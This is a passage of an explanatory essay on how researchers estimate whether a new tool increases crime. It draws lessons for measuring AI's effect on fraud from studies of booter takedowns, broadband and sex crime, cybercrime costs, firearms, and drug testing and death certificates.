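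The researchers had five years of data from sensors that pose as vulnerable machines. When a booter tries to bounce traffic off one, the sensor records the target. The researchers fitted a trend to the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, with separate terms for each month and for Easter, because attacks vary with the school holidays. Then they looked for periods when attacks fell well below the trend.

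They found five, and each closely followed a police action, a court case or the closure of a marketplace:

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Takedown of Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai botnet and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
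| FBI seizes 15 domain names, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

Researchers who find the drops first and then look for causes risk false explanations, because with a long list of events they can explain almost any drop. Collier and colleagues list 12 dated events in the roughly 150 weeks they modelled. A drop at a random time would begin within two weeks after one of these events at most a quarter of the time, so all five drops would match by luck less than once in 1,000 tries. However, several other court cases had no visible effect, so the matches don't show that sentencing usually works.

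Differences between countries support the view that the Webstresser takedown caused the fall in attacks that followed it. Attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe, but did not clearly fall in Russia, where offenders have less reason to fear extradition. Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146%, presumably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation. It is hard to think of an unrelated event that would have produced this pattern in the same month. Luu and Samuel have no comparable breakdown, such as one showing a larger jump in types of crime where chatbots are more useful.

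Collier and colleagues had a second source, the running totals of attacks that booters display on their own websites. Attacks counted this way fell at the same times as in the sensor data, but from March 2019 they grew again while the sensor data stayed roughly flat. The researchers think that booters had switched to attacks sent directly from hijacked machines, which the sensors don't detect. Someone with only the sensor data would have mistaken this change of method for a lasting fall in crime. An AI company could make the same mistake if it banned scammers and then counted scam activity only on its own chatbot.

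The main lesson for AI may be that a tool's removal is easier to study than its arrival, because police take a website offline on a particular day, whereas offenders learn to use a chatbot over months. But studying a removal only measures the effect of losing one supplier while others remain. Customers of booters (websites that sell denial-of-service attacks) usually found another within weeks, and a scammer who loses access to one chatbot can open another in a minute. If fraud doesn't fall after a ban, that is only weak evidence about how much fraud there would be without any chatbots.

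### Comparing the exposed with the less exposed

*Difference-in-differences* adds a comparison group to a before-and-after study. Researchers take the change in a group that the event affected and subtract the change over the same period in a group that it didn't affect, or affected less. This removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally, such as a holiday season.

Collier and colleagues made an informal comparison of this kind. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements, shown only in the UK, that warned young people searching for booters that the attacks were illegal. The researchers scaled the number of attacks on each country to equal 100 in June 2016, then compared how steeply the numbers rose before and during the campaign.

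| | Slope in 2017 | Slope during the campaign | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 3.2 | −0.1 | −3.3 |
| US | 5.3 | 6.8 | +1.5 |
| Difference | | | −4.8 |

UK growth stopped while American growth sped up, so the estimated effect is −4.8, larger than the UK's own change of −3.3.

This estimate assumes that without the advertisements, the UK slope would have changed by as much as the American one. Researchers can't directly test this assumption, called parallel trends, because it concerns something that didn't happen, but they can check whether the trends matched before the advertisements. Here they matched only partly, since American attacks were already growing faster. If we assume instead that UK growth would have sped up by the same *percentage* as American growth, the effect is −4.2, so the choice of assumption matters little here.

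When only two countries are compared, something else in the UK could have caused the difference. A British court sentenced a man over vDOS in the same month that the campaign began. But attacks on the UK were lower than expected for only about three weeks after the sentencing, while growth stayed flat for over six months. Attacks also kept rising until April 2018 in France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia and Poland, which makes the UK the exception among seven countries. If one of the seven had to be the exception, there would be a one in seven chance of it being the UK.

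The method also assumes that the event doesn't affect the comparison group. Displacement breaks this assumption. Suppose Americans and Brazilians each lose $100 million a year to scams, and a gang with a new translation tool moves $20 million of its business from the United States to Brazil. Losses are now $80 million and $120 million. A study that treats Brazil as exposed and the United States as the comparison would find that the tool increased fraud by $40 million, although total losses haven't changed.

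ChatGPT reached most of the world quickly, whereas broadband spread much more slowly. ChatGPT's fast spread makes it hard to find a comparison group without access to it, though differences in language or national restrictions may provide one.

### Broadband and sex crime

Norway's government extended broadband between 2000 and 2008 through a public programme with limited funding, so some municipalities got it years before others. *Broadband Internet* (Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues, 2013) used this difference in timing to test whether internet use increases sex crime.

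The researchers compared places where the infrastructure arrived at different times, because places with many internet users differ from those with few in age, income and much else, which would distort a direct comparison. If early broadband raised internet use in an area by 20 percentage points and recorded crime by 2 cases per 100,000 people, each percentage point would account for 0.1 cases per 100,000. This method, called *instrumental variables*, works only if the timing of the rollout affected crime solely through internet use. What Works Growth, which rates evaluations of local economic policy, explains in its summary of a similar study of firms that the timing was partly random. It rates the method at most four out of five for strength of evidence.

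Bhuller and colleagues found that internet use substantially increased reports of rape and other sex crimes, as well as charges and convictions. They distinguish three possible causes: the internet might make victims more likely to report (a reporting effect), bring potential offenders and victims into contact (a matching effect), or make people more likely to offend (a direct effect).

To separate the first from the other two, the researchers used data on individuals' reporting behaviour, police investigations, charges and convictions. If broadband had only led people to report weaker cases, reports should have risen much more than convictions. The test is imperfect because victims with strong cases may also become more willing to report, but none of the researchers' analyses pointed to reporting as the explanation. They conclude that broadband had a direct effect, possibly through pornography.

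A German study with a similar design, *The Internet Effects on Sex Crime and Murder* (Nolte 2017), had very different results. It found that broadband reduced recorded child sex abuse and had no effect on rape or homicide. The study relied on the fact that households more than 4,200 metres from a telephone network distribution point couldn't get the usual form of broadband. Engineers had chosen the locations of those points in the 1960s, for reasons unrelated to the internet. Nolte also cites an American study, by Kendall, in which internet access reduced rape.

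Nolte tested whether broadband affected reporting by looking at the share of cases that police solved, which should change if easier reporting brings in different cases. The share didn't change, though another test gave weak evidence that broadband had increased reporting. If it had, abuse fell by more than the recorded amount. *The Internet Effects on Sex Crime Offenses*, apparently a later version of the paper, concludes that reporting doesn't explain the result.

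Nolte's estimate is so large that it is hard to believe. It implies that each percentage point of broadband availability prevented 0.059 cases of child abuse per 10,000 people. Availability rose from zero to 84% on average, which would have prevented about 5 cases per 10,000, but police had recorded only about 1 case per 10,000 before broadband. The estimate may hold for small differences between similar places, but it can't describe broadband's effect on the whole country. An estimate of AI's effect from a few places or languages would need the same comparison with recorded cases before anyone scaled it up to a national total.

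The three mechanisms apply quite well to fraud. Chatbots can help victims write complaints, help scammers reach people in new languages, and make fraud attractive to people who would not otherwise have tried it. The test with convictions works poorly for fraud because so few scammers are caught. Bank records of confirmed transfers might work instead, since they depend less on whether victims go to the police.

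Geography is a bigger obstacle. A sex offender and a victim often live in the same area, so local broadband can affect both. But a scammer in Myanmar can defraud someone in Norway whether or not the victim's town has good access to AI. Comparing towns by AI use would mostly show how AI affects victims, including how well it protects them, and would miss how much it helps scammers.

### Seven years of new technology

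Anderson and colleagues took a broader approach than any of these studies. Britain's Ministry of Defence had asked them for reliable figures after a report commissioned by the Cabinet Office put the national cost of cybercrime at £27 billion a year, which experts widely disbelieved. They divided the cost to society into three parts:

- *Direct losses* are what victims suffer from a particular crime, such as stolen money and the time spent resetting accounts.
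- *Indirect losses* fall on society because the crime exists at all, as when people avoid online banking out of fear.
- *Defence costs* are what everyone spends on prevention, including spam filters, fraud detection and police.

"Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime" counts criminals' earnings separately from the costs to society, because the earnings can be tiny by comparison. The network behind a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on stopping spam. For new kinds of cybercrime in general, the paper estimates that indirect and defence costs were at least ten times what the criminals made.

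AI could have the same lopsided effect. If fear of cloned voices makes people stop answering calls from their bank, that is a harm even if nobody loses money to a cloned voice. Defence costs also change the net effect calculated in earlier sections. In the example where AI raised a country's losses from $100 million to $120 million, if the defenders' AI cost $30 million to run, society would be $50 million worse off instead of $20 million.

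Anderson and colleagues also sorted crimes by how much computers had changed them. Traditional frauds that had merely moved online, such as tax and welfare fraud, cost each citizen a few hundred dollars a year. Frauds whose methods had changed a lot, such as payment card fraud, cost tens of dollars. Common scams that the internet made possible, such as fake antivirus software, took in tens of cents per citizen.

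The team repeated the exercise seven years later in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019). By then, smartphones had replaced PCs as most people's main device, social networks had spread almost everywhere, and many services had moved to the cloud. The overall picture was the same, with the same three orders of magnitude. Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* reports that some crimes had grown, including business email compromise and cryptocurrency fraud, while others had shrunk, including the sale of pirated software, music and video. Clayton, a member of the team, adds in the 2019 talk *Plus Ça Change* that fake antivirus software had almost disappeared while tech support scams were growing very rapidly.

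Payment fraud had more than doubled in value, but payments had grown even faster, so fraud took a slightly smaller share of them. A researcher who looked only at losses would have concluded that new technology had made payments more dangerous. Fraud losses since 2022 present the same problem, because if people now make more payments online and hold more cryptocurrency, losses would rise even if scammers were no more effective than before. The headline totals from IC3 and the FTC don't adjust for this.

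Recorded losses can also change when the rules about who pays for fraud change. British losses from card, cheque and online banking fraud fell from £704 million in 2008 to £441 million in 2010, after banks had introduced cards with chips and PINs. Anderson and colleagues suspected that part of the fall came from banks pushing losses onto shops and cardholders, whose losses the industry's figures didn't count. If banks now have to refund more scam victims, or find ways to refund fewer, their figures could change even if the amount of fraud doesn't.

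The cost studies are too coarse to support the conclusion that AI, like the smartphone, will leave the overall picture unchanged. Anderson and colleagues were confident only of the order of magnitude of their figures, though often to within a factor of two. A technology could double a type of fraud without changing an estimate that the fraud costs "tens of dollars" per person. The studies also have no counterfactual, so they can't show what would have happened without smartphones.

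Business email compromise allows a more precise comparison because IC3 has counted it for years. Clayton's talk reports the losses for 2014 to 2018, and IC3's later figures continue the series.

| Period | Losses at the start | Losses at the end | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2018 | $226 million | $1.3 billion | 55% |
| 2018–2022 | $1.3 billion | $2.7 billion | 20% |
| 2022–2025 | $2.7 billion | $3.0 billion | 4% |

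Reported losses grew fastest years before ChatGPT's release and slowest after it. Some of the early growth probably reflects better reporting. Complaints rose more than eightfold between 2014 and 2018, while the average loss per complaint fell from about $94,000 to $64,000, which is consistent with companies starting to report smaller cases. Clayton predicted in 2019 that these losses would eventually fall "once the accountants regain the upper hand". Better checks on payments may explain some of the later slowdown.

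AI could still have increased this type of fraud if losses would otherwise have fallen, but extending the 2018–2022 trend gives expected losses of about $4.7 billion in 2025. That is about $1.7 billion more than the actual losses, so Luu and Samuel's test would imply that the arrival of ChatGPT prevented that amount of business email compromise that year.

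## Firearms: separating the weapon from the intent

Researchers on gun violence have argued since at least the 1950s about a counterfactual much like the one for AI. They disagree about whether victims killed with a gun would have died anyway, from a knife or a beating. After studying killings in Philadelphia, criminologist Marvin Wolfgang argued in 1958 that few of the gun killings would have been avoided if no gun had been at hand, because the offender would have used another weapon to reach the same goal. On this view, few of the many killings that involve guns are attributable to them.

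### Guns and knives in Chicago

In *Is Gun Control Likely To Reduce Violent Killings?* (1968), Zimring tested Wolfgang's claim on Chicago police records. In most of the city's killings, the offender didn't seem determined to kill. In 1967, 82% of killings grew out of altercations over matters such as money, drink or domestic life, and in 54% the offender, the victim or both had been drinking. Only 30% of those who died from gunshots had more than one wound, although most of the guns could have fired again.

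If many attackers have no fixed intention to kill, whether the victim dies may depend on the weapon. Zimring therefore compared guns with knives, the most dangerous weapon attackers would probably use instead.

| Chicago, 1965–67 | Non-fatal attacks | Killings | Share of attacks that killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knives | 16,127 | 391 | 2.4% |
| Firearms | 5,583 | 777 | 12.2% |

Gun attacks were about five times as deadly as knife attacks. To test whether this was because knife attackers were less serious about hurting anyone, Zimring looked at where the wounds were in four weeks of attacks. About 70% of knife attacks wounded a vulnerable area such as the chest, head or back, compared with 56% of gun attacks, so the knife attackers seemed at least as serious. Guns were still two and a half times as deadly even when he counted every gun attack as serious but only the knife attacks that caused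 deep wounds to vulnerable areas.

Zimring called the effect of removing guns "quite substantial" but would not put a number on it, because some killers really were single-minded and nobody could say how many. He rejected a calculation that assumes all 6,360 gun attacks would otherwise have been knife attacks and would have killed at the knife rate. Under that assumption, about 150 people would have died instead of 777, which gives an attributable fraction of 81% for gun killings.

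Experts still disagree about substitution. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, asked gun policy experts what share of prevented gun killings would happen anyway by other means. The median answer was 90% among those who favoured permissive gun laws and 20% among those who favoured restrictive ones. If a policy prevented 100 gun killings, the first group would expect it to save 10 lives and the second 80.

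### Calibre in Boston

Comparing one gun with another removes part of the problem, because everyone in the comparison chose to shoot. Anthony Braga and Philip Cook did this with Boston shootings from 2010 to 2014, in a study summarised in their article *Guns Do Kill People* (The Regulatory Review, 2018). They took all 221 gun homicides and a random 300 of the 1,012 non-fatal shootings, and grouped the 367 cases with a known calibre (roughly, the bullet's width) into small, medium and large. The small group included the .22, the medium group the 9 mm and the large group the .45.

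Shooters were not assigned their guns at random, so those with larger-calibre guns might have been more determined or more skilled. But calibre was not systematically associated with the number of shots, the number or location of wounds, the circumstances of the attack or the characteristics of the victim. Braga and Cook therefore treat calibre as if it were random.

| Calibre | Survivors in sample | Deaths in sample | Estimated death rate in all shootings |
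|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 38 | 23 | 12% |
| Medium | 113 | 100 | 17% |
| Large | 33 | 60 | 29% |

The last column is a rough calculation that scales the sample up to all the shootings, because the sample contains nearly all the deaths but less than a third of the survivors.

Braga and Cook used a regression that controlled for the victim's sex, race, age and criminal history, the police district, and whether the shooting happened indoors. The odds of death were 2.3 times as high with a medium-calibre gun as with a small-calibre one, and 4.5 times as high with a large-calibre one. Braga and Cook then used the regression to estimate that there would have been 39.5% fewer killings if every gun had been small-calibre and nothing else had changed.

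That exact figure is less certain than it looks. Without the controls, the same sample gives a fall of only 24%, a surprisingly large gap if calibre is unrelated to everything else. But the sample also has too few survivors, which makes the death rates look more alike than they are. Scaling up the raw counts, as in the table, gives a fall of about a third. All of these estimates are hard to reconcile with the idea that the shooter's intent determines who dies.

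### The equivalent for scams

Wolfgang agreed that killers used guns, so a count of gun killings could not refute his argument. Zimring, and later Braga and Cook, responded by comparing the outcomes of similar attacks made with different weapons. Like a count of gun killings, IC3's count of AI-related complaints can show how often a tool was reportedly used, but not whether it increased the harm.

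The equivalent for scams would be a set of similar attempts by the same gang on similar targets, some with a chatbot and some without. Suppose a scam compound passes new contacts to whichever worker is free, and half the workers have lost access to ChatGPT. If 3% of contacts pay when the worker has ChatGPT and 2% when the worker doesn't, ChatGPT accounts for a third of the payments in the first group. Researchers would also have to check that the two groups of workers were equally experienced, much as Braga and Cook checked the wounds.

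Such a comparison would miss any scams that only AI makes possible. Zimring's work had the same gap, since no statistics showed how many gun attacks would not have been attempted with a knife. He thought this mattered little, because most killings took place indoors between people who knew each other, so the gun's longer range was seldom decisive. The gap could be much larger for scams, since a chatbot may let a gang contact ten times as many people, or people whose language nobody in the gang speaks.

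The bigger difference is that a shooting leaves physical evidence, such as bullets, casings and a wound, while a message written by a chatbot often leaves none. Boston's police could establish the calibre in 83% of the killings and 63% of the non-fatal cases. Records of failed scams are also mostly missing, because most people who ignore a scam text never tell anyone, whereas people who survive a shooting usually end up in police records.

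Even with guns, the evidence was better for the worst outcomes. Fraud investigators probably also look hardest at the largest losses. If they find AI more often in those cases because they look harder, AI will seem to make scams more costly even if it makes no difference.

### Home-made guns

A new kind of weapon can spread quickly without adding to violence. American police have recovered a growing number of home-made guns, often called ghost guns, which people print or assemble from kits and which usually have no serial number. The federal firearms bureau, ATF, reported that police sent it 1,629 suspected home-made guns for tracing in 2017 and 19,273 in 2021, nearly twelve times as many.

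These figures count home-made guns, whose owners might otherwise have carried another weapon. Suppose a city's police recover 1,000 guns a year from suspects. In the first year 10 are home-made, and five years later 120 are, but the total is still 1,000. Recoveries of home-made guns have risen twelvefold, but the number of armed suspects has not risen. The count can also rise because police have learned to recognise home-made guns and send them for tracing.

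Home-made guns would add to violence if they armed people who couldn't otherwise get a gun, such as teenagers or people who would fail a background check. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to look at the total number of armed offenders or shootings. An earlier federal task force had shown that gun violence was more common where guns were easier to get. *Firearms Homicides and Gun Control Effectiveness* (1972) objects that the case for gun control depends on the total amount of violence, not just gun violence. AI-involved fraud can likewise grow while total fraud stays the same.

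### How often do people defend themselves with guns?

Guns may also prevent crime, so their net effect depends partly on how often people use them in self-defence. Estimates of that frequency differ by a factor of about 40.

The most famous estimate of defensive gun use comes from *Armed Resistance to Crime* (Kleck and Gertz, 1995). In early 1993, interviewers called random phone numbers and asked 4,977 adults whether they or someone in their household had used a gun for protection in the past five years, even without firing it. Those who said yes answered detailed questions. An incident counted only if the person had confronted someone, named a specific crime and at least threatened to use the gun. Supervisors called back everyone who reported an incident. Kleck and Gertz estimated 2.2 to 2.5 million defensive uses a year, based on people's accounts of their own past year.

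The National Crime Victimization Survey, the main US survey of crime victims, gives far lower figures. National Academies reviewers cite an estimate of about 116,000 a year from its data for the early 1990s. McDowall, Wiersema and colleagues reported in 2024 that the survey's averages for four periods between 1987 and 2021 were all between 61,000 and 65,000.

Interviewers in the two surveys ask different people different questions. In the crime survey, they ask about self-protection only after someone has reported being the victim of a crime, and they never ask directly about guns. Kleck and Gertz add that respondents give their names to federal employees, and that most violent crimes happen away from home, where carrying a gun was often illegal, so someone who mentioned a defensive use might be confessing to a crime.

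David Hemenway, a public health researcher, replied that the 2.5 million was an extreme overestimate. It amounts to about 1.3% of adults, so a false-positive rate of 1% could produce most of it, as with surveys of rare frauds. Respondents may also want to appear brave. Hemenway also pointed out that the survey implied defenders believed they had shot about 207,000 people a year, roughly twice the number of gunshot injuries and deaths of every kind in hospital and morgue records.

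*The gun debate's new mythical number* makes a similar comparison, noting that 2.5 million is well above the estimated 1.3 million crimes committed with guns each year. This objection is weaker because people can use a gun against an unarmed burglar.

Kleck and Gertz (1997) replied in *The Illegitimacy of One-Sided Speculation* that Hemenway had looked only for errors that would lower the estimate. A respondent could hide a real incident with a single "no", but inventing one required as many as 19 consistent answers on the spot. They had warned against using the figure for woundings, which came from few cases, and they argued that wounded criminals often avoid hospitals.

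They were right that the balance between the two kinds of error decides the matter, but nearly 99% of respondents could have made a false claim. The 19 questions would also do little to catch someone who described a real incident from two years earlier, or who sincerely saw their own aggression as defence. In *Dual pathways of concealed gun carrying and use from adolescence to adulthood*, nearly 30% of respondents said the target of their first defensive use was neither committing a crime nor arguing or fighting with them.

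Newer surveys haven't settled the dispute. Anestis, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Lifetime and Past-Year Defensive Gun Use*, surveyed 3,000 adults with access to a gun, found that 91.7% had never used one defensively, and concluded that such uses are rare. But 20 of the 3,000 said they had shown a gun to someone threatening them in the past year, which scales up to roughly 700,000 people nationally. That is more than ten times the crime survey's figure, though an estimate based on so few answers is uncertain.

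The newest high estimate is 2.2 million defensive gun uses a year. English (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae*, presented it to the US Supreme Court in September 2026 in support of people challenging bans on certain rifles. English surveyed 51,398 adults and reports that 37.6% of gun owners have used a gun defensively at some point, compared with 8.3% of the people Anestis and colleagues surveyed. English counted only people who personally owned a gun, while the other survey included anyone with access to one, but that difference seems unlikely to explain why English's rate is more than four times as high. English's sample is ten times the size of Kleck and Gertz's, which reduces sampling error but doesn't make people's answers more accurate.

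Even the official range for annual defensive gun uses differs between versions of the same CDC page. *About Firearm Injury and Death*, which the US public health agency last reviewed in September 2026, gives 500,000 to 2.5 million. *CDC Restores Basic Armed Citizen Data*, an article in the National Rifle Association magazine American Rifleman, quotes the page as giving 60,000 to 2.5 million. Both versions cite the same report.

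None of these surveys measures how much crime guns prevent. English reports that in 70.6% of incidents the defence succeeded so well that there was no crime to report, but the defender usually can't know what the other person would have done. Counts of AI used for defence have the same weakness, and a survey asking people whether AI had ever saved them from a scam would be prone to the same mistakes as the gun surveys.

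### Right-to-carry laws

Researchers can look at total crime instead of asking people about defensive uses. From the 1970s onwards, many US states passed right-to-carry laws, which require the authorities to give a concealed-handgun permit to nearly any adult who meets set conditions. If armed citizens deter criminals, crime should fall after such a law passes. But it could also rise, for instance if robbers respond by carrying guns themselves and shooting sooner, as Berkeley Media Studies Group's *Myths about Defensive Gun Use and Permissive Gun Carry Laws* (2000) suggests.

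Economists John Lott and David Mustard compared counties in states with and without right-to-carry laws from 1977 to 1992, and concluded in 1997 that the laws reduced violent crime. In 2004, a National Research Council committee found that the estimates changed with the years included and with seemingly small changes to the control variables. The committee concluded that it couldn't determine from the evidence whether the laws raised or lowered crime. One member dissented, arguing that the evidence that they reduced murder held up.

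In 2019 John Donohue, Abhay Aneja and Kyle Weber reached the opposite conclusion to Lott and Mustard. For each state that adopted a law, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other states whose crime had followed a similar path before the law. Ten years after adoption, violent crime in the adopting states was about 13% to 15% higher than in their synthetic controls.

The choice of comparison states can reverse the estimated effect of a right-to-carry law. Suppose violent crime in a state falls from 500 to 450 cases per 100,000 people after it passes such a law. Over the same years, a drug epidemic in the big cities of other states raises their average from 500 to 550. Compared with that average, the law seems to have prevented 100 cases per 100,000. But if crime in the states most like this one fell from 500 to 400, the law seems to have added 50.

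Donohue and colleagues' method is more convincing because it requires the comparison states to match the adopting states before the law, but it can't rule out that something else changed in the adopting states afterwards. That limitation remains even with decades of data, known dates for the laws, and dozens of states that acted at different times. A study of ChatGPT's effect on fraud would have far fewer comparisons to choose from, and even less chance of showing that its result doesn't depend on which ones it uses.

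## Drugs: testing, death certificates and attributable crime

In 2013, researchers tested the urine of men police had just arrested in Atlanta, Chicago, Denver, New York and Sacramento. The share who tested positive for at least one drug ranged from 63% in Atlanta to 83% in Chicago and Sacramento, according to the *ADAM II 2013 Annual Report* by Hunt, Chapman and colleagues (2014). A positive test shows only that a man took a drug before his arrest. He might have committed the same crime without it, so these results don't show that drugs cause most crime.

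An arrestee who tests positive may have committed the crime long after the drug wore off. The most common drug was marijuana, which the test can detect for up to 30 days after use. In Washington, DC, where the tests didn't cover marijuana, only 27% of arrestees tested positive. Some of the men had also been arrested for drug offences, which involve drugs by definition.

To estimate how much crime is attributable to drugs, researchers would need to test similar men whom police had not arrested. Suppose 70% of arrestees test positive. If 70% of the other men do too, drugs seem to account for none of the arrests. If 60% do, the attributable fraction is about 25%, provided that arrests are rare and the two groups are otherwise alike. The groups probably differ in other ways, though. In four of the five cities, men who tested positive were less likely to have a job than those who tested negative,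 and unemployment could contribute to both drug use and crime.

### Goldstein's three routes

Goldstein (1985), in *The Drugs/Violence Nexus*, distinguished three ways in which drugs can lead to violence, drawing partly on interviews with street opiate users in Harlem:

- *Psychopharmacological* violence comes from a drug's effect on behaviour, as when someone becomes aggressive on PCP or irritable during heroin withdrawal. It includes attacks on people whose own intoxication made them easy targets.
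- *Economic compulsive* violence comes from the need to pay for an expensive drug, usually heroin or cocaine.
- *Systemic* violence comes from the illegal trade. Dealers fight over territory, punish debtors and retaliate against robbers.

Each route has a different counterfactual. If heroin were legal and cheap, users would have less reason to rob people and dealers less reason to shoot each other, but PCP would still make some people violent. Drugs can also prevent violence, and several of Goldstein's subjects took them, typically heroin or tranquilizers, to control violent impulses.

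One crime can involve all three routes. A heroin user who needs money might drink to get up the courage to rob a dealer. Police would record this as a robbery, with no mention of drugs. Some of the people Goldstein interviewed had been attacked over drug debts or fake drugs, and all those who had to explain the attack to police claimed they had simply been robbed.

Investigators could find out more when asked. New York's police department debriefed its detective commanders every year about the homicides in their precincts and classified about 24% of known homicides in 1981 as drug related. The FBI's national statistics had no way to record this information, so New York sometimes counted more drug-related homicides in a year than the FBI reported for the whole country.

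Goldstein had the impression that the drug trade accounted for most of the violence among drug users, but he had no data on the proportions. Collins (1990), in *Summary Thoughts About Drugs and Violence*, argued that Goldstein's model should also include other risk factors.

Little of this list applies to AI. Chatbots don't make their users aggressive, and people don't have to steal to pay for them. The closest match is systemic violence, because the market for a product can cause harm that the product itself doesn't. For example, scams that use AI as a lure exploit demand for AI products.

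### Checking what arrestees say

Government researchers began testing arrestees for drugs in 1987 under the Drug Use Forecasting programme. It covered 23 sites, but its samples were not statistically representative, according to the National Institute of Justice. Arrestee Drug Abuse Monitoring (ADAM) replaced it in 2000 and selected arrestees at random. ADAM lost its funding in 2003, returned on a smaller scale in 2007 and ended after 2013.

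In that last year, interviewers questioned 1,888 men within 48 hours of arrest and collected 1,681 urine samples. They promised confidentiality and asked about drug use over the past 3, 7 and 30 days, so researchers could match each answer to the period that drug's test covers.

| Drug | Answers that agreed with the test | Users who admitted use, among those testing positive |
|---|---|---|
| Marijuana | 83% | 83% |
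| Cocaine | 87% | 38% |
| Opiates | 94% | 50% |
| Methamphetamine | 95% | 63% |

Agreement in the middle column is high mostly because few of the men had used the harder drugs, so it doesn't show that users answered honestly. Suppose 10 of 100 men have used opiates and only 5 of those 10 admit it. The other 90 truthfully say they haven't, so 95% of the answers agree with the test even though half the users lied.

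If 38% of cocaine users admit using it, actual use is about 2.6 times the rate reported in interviews. But Hunt and colleagues found that admission rates varied too much between places to use one multiplier everywhere. Among men who tested positive for opiates, 65% admitted use in Chicago and 22% in Atlanta. If 5% of arrestees in each city admitted using opiates, the true rates would be about 8% in Chicago and 23% in Atlanta. Using the average admission rate of 50% would give 10% for both cities.

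In Atlanta, users also became much less likely to admit using marijuana, cocaine or heroin, so a survey without urine tests could have shown drug use falling when it wasn't. Among men who tested positive for cocaine or opiates, younger men were less likely to admit using them than older men were.

An objective check on a random sample can therefore correct a much larger set of unverified answers, as forensic examination of a sample of scams might correct victims' guesses about whether AI was used. But the sample has to cover the same places, years and kinds of people as the answers. Researchers also have to account for refusals. About 11% of the men interviewed in 2013 gave no urine, and some of them may have been hiding drug use. The researchers used each man's answers to estimate his chance of testing positive, then filled in the missing results at random using those chances. This works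 less well if men who refuse the test lie more often than men who take it.

### Death certificates without a drug

Overdose statistics had a similar gap. Medical examiners or coroners usually complete the death certificate after a fatal overdose in the United States. In 2012 they named no specific drug on almost a quarter of the certificates for drug deaths, so official counts of opioid deaths were too low.

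Ruhm (2016), in *Drug poisoning deaths in the United States, 1999–2012*, estimated what the certificates would have shown if every one had named a drug. He used the fact that some counties recorded drugs much more thoroughly than others. His model was

probability that the certificate lists the drug = Φ(α + β × SPECIFY + γ × X)

SPECIFY is the share of the county's drug deaths for which the certificate names at least one drug. X stands for the person's age, sex, race, education and marital status, and for the region and day of the week. Φ turns the result into a probability. After fitting the model to all the deaths, Ruhm set SPECIFY to 1 for every county, recalculated each probability and averaged them.

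For 2012, Ruhm's adjustment for death certificates that name no drug raised the share of drug deaths involving opioid painkillers from 38.6% to 54.3%, and the number of such deaths from 16,007 to 22,534. A simpler method, which assumes that the unnamed drugs had the same mix as the named ones, gives about 21,100 deaths (16,007/0.758). Ruhm's figure may be higher because counties that nearly always name a drug also tend to list more drugs per death.

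In a later paper, Ruhm raised the count of all opioid deaths in 2015 from 33,091 to about 40,000, and found that the official figures were too low in every year from 1999. In *Using contributing causes of death improves prediction of opioid involvement*, Boslett, Denham and Hill (2020) used the other causes of death listed on each certificate to estimate that opioids were involved in 72% of the unclassified overdoses from 1999 to 2016. That raised the count of opioid deaths by about 99,000, or 28%. These corrections don't change the total number of overdose deaths.

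Ruhm's method assumes that counties with poor records would resemble similar counties with good ones if they recorded drugs as thoroughly. *Validating imputation procedures to calculate corrected opioid-involved overdose deaths* (Gupta, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) tested the method in Marion County, Indiana, where death certificates could be linked to toxicology results. For 2016, the method estimated 233 opioid deaths and toxicology showed 231. Over six years, its estimates were within about 3% of the true number, and those from the simpler method were within 5%. This strongly supports the correction, though the evidence comes from only one county.

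Better record-keeping can make drug deaths appear to rise faster than they did. *Methodological Complexities in Quantifying Rates of Fatal Opioid-Related Overdose* (Slavova, Delcher and colleagues, 2019) reports that South Carolina's recorded death rate from prescription opioids nearly doubled, from 4.7 per 100,000 people in 2013 to 9.3 in 2014. The state had begun collecting specific drug names, and the share of overdose death certificates that named one rose from 58% to 94%. Dividing each year's rate by that year's share gives 8.1 and 9.9, a rise of about 21% instead of 98%.

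By 2024, death certificates for 96% of American overdose deaths named a specific drug, according to CDC's *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2023–2024* (2026). But naming a drug doesn't establish how much it contributed. Slavova and colleagues distinguish deaths that a drug caused from deaths in which a laboratory only detected it. When several drugs are present, examiners usually can't separate their effects, so they customarily list them all. *Drugs Most Frequently Involved in Drug Overdose Deaths* (Garnett, Cisewski and Ahmad, 2026) reports that 69% of overdose deaths in 2023 involved fentanyl, 32% methamphetamine and 30% cocaine. These percentages add up to 131% because one death can involve several drugs, so they don't measure each drug's share of responsibility.

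Fraud records are harder to correct than death certificates because their gaps are invisible. A death certificate that lists only an "unspecified drug" is obviously incomplete, but a complaint from someone who didn't notice a chatbot looks the same as a complaint about a scam that didn't use one. There is also no known place with complete police or bank records of AI use that could serve as Ruhm's well-documented counties did.

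### An index of crack cocaine

Nobody directly measured how much crack cocaine people used in each American city during the 1980s. Fryer, Heaton and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring the Impact of Crack Cocaine*, inferred it from five signs: cocaine arrests, cocaine-related emergency room visits, cocaine deaths, newspaper mentions of crack and federal drug seizures.

Each of these is a poor measure on its own. Arrests, for example, may rise because police are trying harder. According to the grant summary on Grantome, the researchers reasoned that crack's arrival makes previously unrelated outcomes rise and fall together. *Factor analysis* estimates the hidden cause from these shared movements.

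In the simplest version, the correlation between two signs is the product of each sign's correlation with the hidden cause, here crack. Suppose that across cities, arrests have a correlation of 0.48 with emergency visits and 0.40 with deaths, and visits have a correlation of 0.30 with deaths. The correlation between arrests and crack must be √(0.48 × 0.40/0.30), or 0.8, even though nobody measured crack. The same calculation gives 0.6 for visits and 0.5 for deaths. The index can give more weight to the signs that follow crack most closely.

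The calculation can't show what the hidden cause is. A panic about crack could also produce more arrests, seizures and newspaper stories at the same time, although it would have less effect on deaths. Fryer and colleagues found that their index matched many of the places and times that ethnographers and popular accounts described. The match is reassuring, but it isn't a fully independent test because some popular accounts may have come from the same newspapers.

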